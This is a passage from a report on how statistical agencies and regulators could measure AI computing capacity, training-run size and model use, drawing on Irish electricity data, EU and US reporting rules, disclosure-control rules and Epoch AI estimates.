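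### Electricity meters in Ireland

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) uses electricity meter readings to produce the longest official series on data centres among those discussed here. It receives data on all of the roughly 2.6 million meters connected to the mains network, but the records do not show which meters belong to data centres. According to the background notes to the CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*, staff identify them by checking what business each of the largest electricity users is in, searching for the names and aliases of known operators, and examining every meter that records more than one gigawatt hour (GWh) a year, or more than half that in certain business parks.

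There is no agreed definition of a data centre, so the CSO looks for high electricity consumption that neither a large workforce nor another activity, such as making cement, can explain. It may revise the figures for any year when it finds a meter it had missed. New data centres are easy to miss because they use little power at first.

By this method, data centres used 7,663 GWh in 2025, or 23 percent of Ireland's metered electricity, up from 5 percent in 2015. The CSO published the 2025 figures in July 2026, with a breakdown by quarter. Few countries publish this much detail, but the series is a poor indicator of AI computing. Consumption grew by 31 percent in 2022, nearly all of it before the release of ChatGPT that November. Growth then slowed to 20 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in each of the next two years, while companies elsewhere were buying record numbers of AI chips. It probably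 slowed because grid connections in Ireland had become hard to get. Much of the electricity also goes to storage, video and ordinary business software.

In *Making AI Count*, a paper on how economic statistics should deal with AI, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) call growth in national electricity output "a useful indicator of AI usage". The Irish figures suggest that this indicator can fail for a single country, because companies choose where to build data centres. It could work better for the world as a whole, since the global total would still include a data centre that Ireland turned away and another country accepted. The meter data also leave out electricity that data centres generate themselves, which matters more as developers install their own gas turbines.

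### Compulsory reporting in the European Union

The EU collects data from operators under the Energy Efficiency Directive. A data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment has to report its energy and water use to a European database every year, and the European Commission publishes totals on an online dashboard. The first reports were due in September 2024. Although reporting was mandatory, only about 770 facilities sent a report, roughly 36 percent of the more than 2,000 that should have, according to *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the Commission's technical report. *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, a note by the law firm DLA Piper, mentions the commercial sensitivity of the data as one of the main difficulties.

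Operators must also report the capacity of their computing equipment, which seems closer to what AI forecasters need, but the industry association EUDCA says the duty covers only equipment installed after 6 June 2024. If a data centre has 10,000 servers and replaces 2,000 of them each year, its reported capacity would rise from 2,000 to 10,000 servers over five years, although the actual number stays the same. Until operators have replaced most of their older machines, part of the growth in the EU total will come from replacing equipment that was not counted before.

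The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA)'s own count, reported in Enlit World's *Europe's data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*, shows the power capacity of computing equipment in European data centres rising 40 percent, from 10,539 megawatts in 2023 to 14,784 megawatts in 2025. The count relies on information from the association's members and covers more than the EU. It measures the maximum power the equipment could draw, which is higher than a meter would record.

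In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a public rating for each data centre above 500 kilowatts. Labels could appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Publishing data on individual sites would help outside researchers match electricity use to particular companies. The rating would cover energy, water, waste heat and grid flexibility, but not which chips a site contains.

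### The planned US survey

The United States has more AI computing than any other country but does not yet officially measure how much electricity that computing uses. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began three voluntary pilot surveys of data centres in March 2026. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site. In a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren published, the EIA's administrator described the pilots as a step towards "a nationwide mandatory survey" and announced a second round in at least three more states.

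On 27 November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a national survey of data centres, described in Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment would complete a form once a year, and the agency expects about 1,400 responses taking nearly nine hours each. The first survey would run in 2027 and cover 2026. The agency would publish only aggregate figures. Its notice does not list the questions or state whether answering will be compulsory, and whether it is compulsory may matter most. If the EU got reports from about a third of its data centres when the law required them, a voluntary US survey could easily do worse, and missing a few very large sites would distort the total.

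*美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, adds that the agency's definition of a data centre also covers a campus of several buildings sharing power and cooling. That definition would suit AI well, because developers build their largest training clusters as campuses. The article also reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its existing form for electricity suppliers. According to the same article, the federal energy regulator has approved a rule requiring utilities to enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. Such a register would list most sites big enough for frontier training, though its purpose is to protect the grid.

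US figures for data centre electricity use currently come from a model. Data centres used about 176 terawatt hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), which takes the estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), projects 649 terawatt hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity, with scenarios ranging from 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

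Smith and colleagues estimate electricity use by multiplying shipments of computing equipment by the electricity each device uses. Their estimates are unsuitable for working out how many chips the country has, because dividing them by the electricity per chip only recovers the shipment data, plus any errors added on the way. The planned survey would provide the first independent check.

### From megawatts to chips

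Ireland's measured total can show how wide the errors are when someone does convert electricity into chips. Spread over the 8,760 hours of the year, 7,663 GWh is an average of 875 megawatts, or 875,000 kilowatts. The number of AI chips is then

average power × AI share ÷ (overhead × power per chip).

The AI share is the part of the electricity used by servers with AI chips, including their cooling. Overhead is a data centre's total electricity divided by what its computing equipment uses. The Chinese report gives 1.34 for China's largest facilities. Power per chip includes the chip's share of the server and network around it. For an H100, which Nvidia rates at 0.7 kilowatts by itself, 1.2 kilowatts is a reasonable allowance.

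No agency measures the AI share in Ireland. Assuming 15 percent, with an overhead of 1.25, the answer is

875,000 × 0.15 ÷ (1.25 × 1.2) = 87,500 H100s.

The estimate falls to about 22,000 chips with an AI share of 5 percent, an overhead of 1.4 and 1.4 kilowatts per chip. It rises to about 239,000 with a share of 30 percent, an overhead of 1.1 and 1.0 kilowatts per chip. The highest estimate is nearly eleven times the lowest, mostly because of the AI share. For a campus known to contain only H100s, only the other two assumptions vary, and the highest estimate is less than twice the lowest. Electricity use is therefore a much better guide to the number of chips at a single AI site than in a country.

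All of this assumes the chips are H100s. A server built with Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs about 0.4 PFLOPS of 16-bit calculations per kilowatt, while one built with the B200, from 2024, performs about 1.25. An operator that replaces the older chips with the newer ones can roughly triple its capacity without using more electricity. A forecaster who used electricity growth to measure growth in computing would miss this increase.

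A statistical agency could remove most of the error by also asking how much of the electricity goes to AI servers and which chips those servers contain. The EIA's pilots included questions on "server metrics", and the national survey may do so too. Disclosure control would still limit what the agency could publish, because a small number of sites use most of the electricity, as the CSO reports for Ireland.

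### Customs and construction data

Most countries import their AI chips, and customs offices record the value of imports every month. They sort goods by an international list of codes, and the code for computer processing units, 8471.50, covers both AI servers and ordinary ones. If a country imports $3 billion of goods under this code, and all of them are AI servers with eight chips each at $300,000 per server, it has received 80,000 AI chips. If a third of the money went on ordinary servers and the AI servers cost $400,000 each, it has received 40,000.

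Servers that a firm assembles domestically from imported parts come under other codes, and smuggled chips do not come under any code. Adding up several countries' trade figures counts some chips more than once, because a chip may leave Taiwan by itself, enter Mexico as a part and reach the United States inside a finished server. For this reason, Coyle and Poquiz want much more detailed trade statistics. A separate customs code for servers with AI chips would be a modest change and would improve the data considerably, although an internationally agreed code takes years to introduce.

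The US Census Bureau estimates monthly spending on data centre construction as the work proceeds, often well before chips are installed. The figure covers the building, including its wiring and cooling, but not the servers, which usually cost more than everything else in an AI data centre combined. It also combines AI sites with those for storage and ordinary cloud services. An increase in construction spending is therefore a useful sign that capacity will grow over the next year or two, but it gives little idea of how much.

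### Spending on AI services

Goldschlag reports that the Census Bureau is also set to ask businesses in a broad set of sectors about their expenses for AI technologies, in the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. That survey replaced seven older ones in 2023, including the one on capital expenditure. Part of the sample answers for individual sites, so the bureau could publish figures by region.

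This would partly fill the gap left by surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI. Coyle and Poquiz argue that agencies should find out which AI services firms buy, since existing surveys usually combine them with other software. But in mid-2026 the bureau had published only the results for 2023, so the first AI figures are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Like Ramp's payment data, the spending figures will miss free use. Coyle and Poquiz cite May 2025 figures of 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service out of about 400 million weekly users, so roughly 96 percent of users paid nothing for it. Businesses pay more often than households, but AI included in an office software package has no separate price, so the person filling in the form would have to guess how much was spent on it.

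### AI in the national accounts

The System of National Accounts is the international standard for calculating GDP. Its 2025 edition makes AI its own category of software, so that countries can report investment in AI separately. It also treats data as an asset for the first time. Countries will take years to adopt the new edition, and some will start with less detailed statistics. Coyle and Poquiz point out that the UK and EU figures do not yet separate the development of software from the purchase of copies.

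The new line will not measure the amount of computing. When a company develops software for its own use, national accountants normally value it by adding up the costs, such as wages, services and the use of equipment. Suppose a developer trains a model for $100 million, and a year later trains another for $50 million using the same number of operations on cheaper chips. The recorded investment halves, although the amount of computing is the same. Chips are counted under computer equipment, together with all other kinds of machines.

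Data will also be valued at the sum of their production costs, but Coyle and Poquiz observe that data become more valuable as the models trained on them improve. The same collection of text could be worth far more to a developer in 2026 than in 2020, even if the cost of gathering it had not changed.

### Separating price from quantity

Statisticians usually turn spending into a quantity by dividing it by a price index, and this is the step most likely to fail for AI. In an example with invented prices, a company spends $100 million in the first year on 4,000 H100s at $25,000 each, which have a total capacity of about 3,960 PFLOPS. In the second year it spends $120 million on 3,000 newer chips, which cost $40,000 and provide 2.25 PFLOPS each, for a total capacity of 6,750 PFLOPS. Its spending rose by 20 percent, the number of chips it bought fell by 25 percent, and the capacity it bought rose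 by 70 percent.

The simplest price index compares the price of the same item in successive periods. If an H100 still costs $25,000 in the second year, the index does not change, and the statistics show growth of 20 percent instead of 70. Agencies can correct for this with hedonic methods, which estimate how much buyers pay for each characteristic of a product and adjust the price when those characteristics improve. These methods are fairly easy to apply to chips because manufacturers publish their speed.

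Quality changes are much harder to measure in AI services. Coyle and Poquiz explain that hedonic methods suit products with visible, fairly stable characteristics, such as cars, whereas an AI service can improve a great deal with no change in price. A subscription may cost $20 a month for three years while the model behind it goes from drafting letters to writing whole programs. The price index and spending per customer would both stay the same.

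Spending can also exaggerate growth. Chip makers can raise prices in a shortage, so a country's spending may rise by half without any increase in chips delivered. Because the error can go in either direction, a forecaster cannot correct it with a fixed factor. Goldschlag mentions a proposal by the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson to add data on AI investment and use to US national statistics, so that AI's effect on national income is not underestimated. That would require better price indices, whatever other data the agencies collected.

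Price indexes can't solve the measurement problems that arise when computing crosses borders. If a French bank rents chips in Norway from an American company, the expense appears in France, the electricity use in Norway and much of the profit in the United States. Coyle and Poquiz call for accounts that trace such flows between countries. Until these exist, anyone who combines one country's spending with another's electricity use risks counting the same chips twice or not at all.

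Some of the missing price data may already be available. Cloud providers publish hourly rental prices for many of the chips that the OECD looks up, so the same program could record what a standard amount of computing costs in each country. Dividing spending on rented chips by that price would give a rough estimate of how much computing was rented. The estimate would be least reliable for the biggest AI developers, who negotiate their own prices.

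## From national capacity to the size of a training run

Even a perfect count of a country's AI chips would not give the size of its largest training run. Capacity is a rate, whereas training compute is the total computation one developer performs over weeks or months on the chips it assigns to one model.

### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

The training compute of a run is

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds.

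A run that uses 100,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and 40 percent of that peak achieved, takes

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

An H100 has almost exactly that peak speed when it works with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because hardware fails. Outsiders usually have to guess it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training at two Chinese companies. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, because generating the attempts uses chips less efficiently. One run can therefore use several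 times as many FLOP as another on the same chips for the same number of days.

Denain and Wu use the same relationship to convert FLOP into money, and it also works in reverse:

FLOP = spending ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × share of peak achieved.

At $2 per GPU-hour and 25 percent utilisation, $500 million spent on one run on H100s buys about 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Denain and Wu's ranges for price ($1.50 to $3.00) and utilisation together give 0.9 to 4.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Even if a statistical agency knew exactly what a developer had spent on a run, its estimate of the FLOP could therefore be uncertain by a factor of nearly five.

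### One national total, many possible runs

A country might have a million AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The size of its largest training run would depend on who has the chips and how they use them.

| Use of the million chips | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One developer trains a model on 300,000 chips for 120 days at 40 percent of peak | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
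| One developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days at 40 percent; the other chips serve users | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 25 developers have 40,000 chips each, and none trains on more than 20,000 for 60 days at 30 percent | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| All the chips run models that developers trained abroad | 0 |

The official capacity figure is the same in all four cases. Growth in capacity is no better a guide to the size of the largest training run. If cloud companies install another million chips to serve users, capacity doubles but the largest run stays the same size.

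A national total sets an upper limit on the size of a training run, which is useful for small countries. A country with 5,000 of these chips would need about 19 months to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP even if it used them for nothing else, so a claim that it did so in three months must be false. For a large country, the limit is too high to be useful. China's reported capacity, if it refers to 16-bit operations, would allow a 90-day run of about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, ten times the largest publicly known run.

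### How little of the capacity goes into final training runs

Estimating training compute from national capacity requires knowing how the chips are divided among companies and tasks. No statistical agency collects this information. The best estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers and measures capacity in H100-equivalents.

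| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running, and the five developers' share is 38 percent. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the share is 51 percent. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent. Much of the computing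 outside the five developers probably goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable models and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

Each developer then splits its capacity between research and inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI used more of its capacity for research than for inference in 2024, and the split was roughly even in 2025. Most research computing goes to running experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, of which 9.6 percent paid for the final training runs of released models. Their estimates for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai are 22.6 and 12.3 percent. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of computing operations is probably higher than these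 shares of spending.

Multiplying the shares gives a rough estimate of how much computing capacity goes into final training runs. If OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's running capacity, used half of it for research and put 10 to 23 percent of that half into final runs, those runs took between 0.5 and 1.7 percent of the world's capacity. The calculation mixes years and companies, and several models shared that capacity. Still, it suggests that very little of the capacity counted in a statistic is used to train the largest models.

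An agency could not estimate the size of a training run by multiplying national capacity by a fixed ratio, because developers' shares of computing capacity are changing. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading developers start with a joint share of 20 percent and keep growing a third faster than the world, their share will double in two and a half years.

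The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai exist only because both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish a prospectus. Denain and Wu call the lack of reliable data on computing expenses the main obstacle to studying more companies. In March 2026 they hoped that the planned listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would supply some. So far, stock-market rules have produced better data on this question than statistical surveys.

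A survey of developers could ask for chip-hours by purpose. The categories would need careful definitions, since using a model to write training data for its successor is technically inference but economically research. Google and Meta would also have trouble separating their frontier AI work from their core business, such as ranking advertisements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that this line is not always clear, which partly explains why the interval for Google DeepMind is so wide.

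### Rented chips and foreign data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI). A survey of chip ownership would therefore attribute Colossus 1 to xAI instead of Anthropic, and would show almost no chips for Anthropic.

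In that case the owner, the user and the chips are at least all in the United States. Take an American developer that trains a model on 100,000 chips in Norway, which it rents from a British cloud company. The answers depend on the question:

- If agencies ask which chips a firm owns, the British company reports 100,000 in Britain and the developer reports none.
- If they ask what equipment is on a firm's sites, the data centre reports 100,000 in Norway.
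- If they ask about spending on cloud services, the developer reports an amount of money in the United States.
- If they ask how many operations the firm's largest training run took, wherever the chips were, the developer reports the run itself.

Only the last question measures what a forecaster of training compute wants to know, and it does not fit easily into existing surveys. A business register covers firms and sites in the agency's own country. The Census Bureau generally tells companies to report only domestic operations in its surveys, so a developer that followed the instructions would leave out the run in Norway. If it had trained the model through a Norwegian subsidiary, that subsidiary would not be on the US register. The Bureau of Economic Analysis does survey American companies about their foreign subsidiaries and the services they buy from foreign suppliers, including cloud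 computing. These surveys collect dollar amounts and job counts, so the uncertainty about prices and utilisation remains.

Google DeepMind presents the reverse problem. It is based in London but gets its chips from its American parent, so a British survey could reach the people who plan the training runs and find that their company neither buys nor owns the computers.

Developers also account differently for computing that cloud companies use to run their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Anthropic pays for that computing and records all the revenue as its own. Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models for its customers, but before 2026 OpenAI recorded only 20 percent of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. If a survey asked both developers how much computing they paid for, their answers could differ for the same activity even if both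 were correct. Epoch AI thinks the treatment of such arrangements changes its estimates by around 10 to 25 percent.

The double counting that distorts international totals does not affect a maximum, because the largest training run in the world is the same size whether one country reports it or two. Agencies would not have to agree on which country a run belongs to, as long as at least one of them asked about it.

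### When a total gives one company away

Disclosure control would still limit what the agency could publish from a complete survey. Suppose a country has three developers, A, B and C, with 70, 25 and 5 units of capacity, and the agency publishes the total of 100. B can subtract its own 25 to learn that A has at most 75. If B also knows from the trade press that C has no more than 5, it can place A between 70 and 75. Nobody outside the industry could do this, but A most wants to hide the figure from its competitors.

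Many agencies guard against this with the p-percent rule. It forbids publishing a total if the second-largest respondent could use it to estimate the largest one's figure to within p percent. In symbols, the agency withholds the total if

total − largest − second-largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest.

Here the left side is 100 − 70 − 25 = 5. If p is 10, the right side is 7, so the agency cannot publish the total. It could publish if p were 5, because the right side would then be 3.5. Agencies usually keep p secret because knowing it would help competitors narrow down the withheld figures. If there are only two developers, the left side is zero and the total fails the test whatever p is.

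To protect one figure, an agency often has to withhold a second. If it publishes a national total and the figure for every region except one, anyone can find the missing figure by subtraction. Even the BTOS withholds more than a quarter of its state-level figures for disclosure control, by Goldschlag's count, and data on a few AI developers would have far fewer respondents in each cell.

The p-percent rule would not necessarily prevent an agency from publishing an American total, though. Epoch AI estimates that the three smallest of the five developers have a combined 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is 161 percent of OpenAI's capacity. The second-largest developer could therefore learn very little about OpenAI's capacity from the total for all five. If developers answered truthfully, an agency could publish that total under any plausible p.

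The statistical office could not publish the size of the largest training run, because that would reveal one company's answer. Leaving out the name would do little to hide the company, since there are few candidates and every other developer would know that the run was not its own. In countries with one or two large developers, a total would reveal just as much.

### Ways of publishing something anyway

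One remedy is to ask for consent. Canada's Statistics Act lets Statistics Canada release information about a business that has agreed in writing. In the example above, with p at 10, the agency would need only A's agreement to publish the total of 100. It still could not publish A's own 70, because C could subtract that and its own 5 from the total and find that B has exactly 25.

Some developers publish such information when it suits them. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is why Epoch AI knows more about it than about its competitors. But a data series that depends on voluntary disclosure can end whenever the leading company decides to stop publishing, and a company may be most likely to stop when it has just pulled ahead.

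Another remedy is to publish a range, such as "the largest run this year took between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP". If training compute grows fivefold a year, the frontier takes about 17 months to cross a range that wide, and about nine months to cross a range half as wide on a logarithmic scale. The published range would therefore change often enough to settle some forecasts. Competitors would learn little that they could not guess, except just after the range changes, when they would know that the largest run is close to the boundary. An agency could reduce this problem by updating only once a year.

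An agency could also publish the sum of the few largest runs. If five developers' largest runs took 10, 3, 2, 2 and 1 units, the total of 18 implies only that the largest is between 3.6 and 18. The sum of the top three is 15, which puts the largest between 5 and 15. This sum passes the p-percent test at 10 percent, because subtracting the two largest runs leaves 2 (15 − 10 − 3), which is more than a tenth of the largest run. The agency could publish only one of the two sums, because the developer with the fourth-largest run could otherwise subtract 15 and its own 2 from 18 and learn that the fifth took 1.

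The simplest way to protect commercially sensitive figures is to publish them late, when they have little value to competitors, but by then they may also be of little use to forecasters.

Countries could combine their data, though the result would still be a total rather than a maximum. Adding two foreign developers with 20 and 15 units to A, B and C raises the total to 135 and the left side of the test to 40, which is far above 7. None of the countries could then publish its own total, because subtracting 35 from 135 would reveal the 100 that the rule forbids publishing. Confidentiality laws also tend to stop agencies from sharing companies' answers with each other, so governments might have to change the law first.

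Publishing a range looks like the best of these options for the size of the largest run. It answers the question directly and in principle needs no one's permission, though an agency's lawyers would still have to accept that a wide range about one unnamed company does not disclose that company's data.

### What the European Union collects and what it publishes

Under the EU's AI Act, developers report to the European Commission's AI Office, a regulator that may act on what it learns about named companies. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total.

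According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The notification can therefore come before training has finished, much earlier than any business survey could detect the training run. Providers must also keep technical documentation that covers the computing and energy used, but they hand it over only when the AI Office asks. The public gets a summary of the content used for training, which does not have to include the amount of computing. Providers send their notifications, incident reports and safety documents through a confidential platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

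The act also obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets, according to the copy of the legal text in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.6*. There seems to be no such list yet. The Commission's guidelines page had none in April 2026, and neither did the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* a month later, although providers had been required to notify the Commission of such models for at least eight months by then. In September 2026 the Commission declined to say even which versions of models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

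The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received one, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, but the Commission did not name them all. The AI Office may soon have more complete information about training compute than any statistical agency.

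The EU's records will still have gaps. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Chinese commentary also points out that the act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission does count a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product or service for others. But a model that a developer uses only for its own research could arguably stay outside the rules, however much computing went into it. If developers use their largest models only for research, the EU's records could leave those models out.

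The list, if published, would name models but not give the amount of computing used to train them. A model could be on it because its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or because the Commission had designated it for other reasons. The largest known run took about 50 times that threshold. In 2024 the threshold covered "a handful of companies", according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). By April 2026 tens of models were expected to pass it within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission says it is reviewing the threshold. Raising it would bring the list closer to the frontier but would also create another series break, because the number of listed models would fall for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

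The AI Office could avoid both problems by publishing the number of notified models in each range of training compute, for instance from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> and from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>. The highest range with any models in it would include the notified model with the most training compute, and a change in the legal threshold would affect only the lowest ranges.

### Reporting in the United States

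The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report to the government any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and any computing cluster with a peak above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, the size of the 100,000-chip cluster in the first example above. The government would have received data on both capacity and runs, though not for publication. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and no published federal rule has since imposed an equivalent duty.

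State laws cover some of the same companies. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to the Chinese commentary, later retraining counts towards this total. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then adds 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in further training therefore exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does alone. Anyone comparing figures from different sources has to check whether they include later training.

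SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report when they deploy a new model, but not to disclose how much computing the model took. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further by explicitly covering development as well as release. But the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin with deployment, so, like the EU's, they miss unreleased models.

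A company that publishes a framework because SB 53 requires it to is in effect acknowledging a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The number of such companies therefore roughly indicates how many developers have passed this threshold, but not how far they have exceeded it.

### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed runs

Without official figures, forecasters mostly rely on Epoch AI's database of models. To find large models, Epoch AI reviewed new releases by developers with enough hardware, the top scores on tests and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded models on the website Hugging Face. This search plays the role of the business register in a survey, but it can only find models that somebody has made public.

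Epoch AI then uses the best method that the available information allows. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, the calculation is simple, because training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, a small unit of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about

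6 × 4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

For other models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, using the formula at the start of this section. Sometimes it has only a comment about the cost of training. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used this to derive a range of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>, whose upper end is about nine times the lower.

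When even that is missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve to models whose training compute is known and finds the amount that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median over all tests. To check the method, it left out known models one at a time and estimated their compute as if it were unknown. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

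The method has become less useful over time. Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because part of their performance comes from computing done when they are used. Developers also keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of computing, so a curve fitted to older models tends to overestimate the computing used to train newer ones.

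By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. It rated its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33, and none of those nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For eight of the 33 it gave no figure. The estimates are therefore weakest for the companies most likely to have carried out the largest training run.

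Epoch AI's estimates of developers' total capacity are better supported, at least for OpenAI. It estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.74 million H100-equivalents based on the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed, and 1.64 million based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. For the end of 2024 the two methods differ more, at 384,000 and 506,000. Anthropic has not disclosed its capacity, so Epoch AI relied mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI put it at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the discrepancy. A statistical agency with the power to compel disclosure could get the figure from Anthropic instead of relying on a competitor's guess.

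As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval from fourfold to sixfold. The interval does not account for the possibility that the trend has changed, and Epoch AI notes that it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

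Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the frontier has kept growing fivefold a year since then, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by December 2026, ten times the known record. The growth rates at the ends of Epoch AI's interval give 3.6 and 6.4 × 10<sup>27</sup>. All the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, training a single model for 90 days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, would have performed about 5.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A run on the trend line would therefore have needed roughly OpenAI's entire fleet of a year ago, or about a quarter of its current fleet if the fleet has quadrupled again in 2026, as Epoch AI expected in May. That is possible, but it is a much larger share than the estimates for 2024 suggest for final training runs. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have concentrated more of their chips on one model, but the published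 data are not enough to tell which.

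## Counting model use in tokens and provider records

The share of firms that use AI does not show how much they use it. The companies that run the models know the amount because they meter every request in tokens for billing. Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens from a fixed list, each of which may be a short word, part of a long word or a Chinese character. 环球网's *小词元撬动智能经济大市场* explains that sound is split into very short slices and each video frame into small squares. A token count normally includes both what the model reads and what it writes, so if someone pastes in a letter of 2,000 tokens and gets a summary of 300, the count rises by 2,300.

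China publishes a national token count, the clearest case so far of a state measuring AI use by volume. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of China's internet regulator, sees tokens as a new way to observe how active AI is and how far it has spread through industry, according to China Daily's *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says* (2026). But tokens measure how much the models process, which can grow much faster than the useful work they do.

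### Why a token count can rise without more useful work

Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Meta reported that its Llama 3 models used up to 15 percent fewer tokens than Llama 2 for the same text. If every user in a country moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the national token count could fall by up to 15 percent with no change in use.

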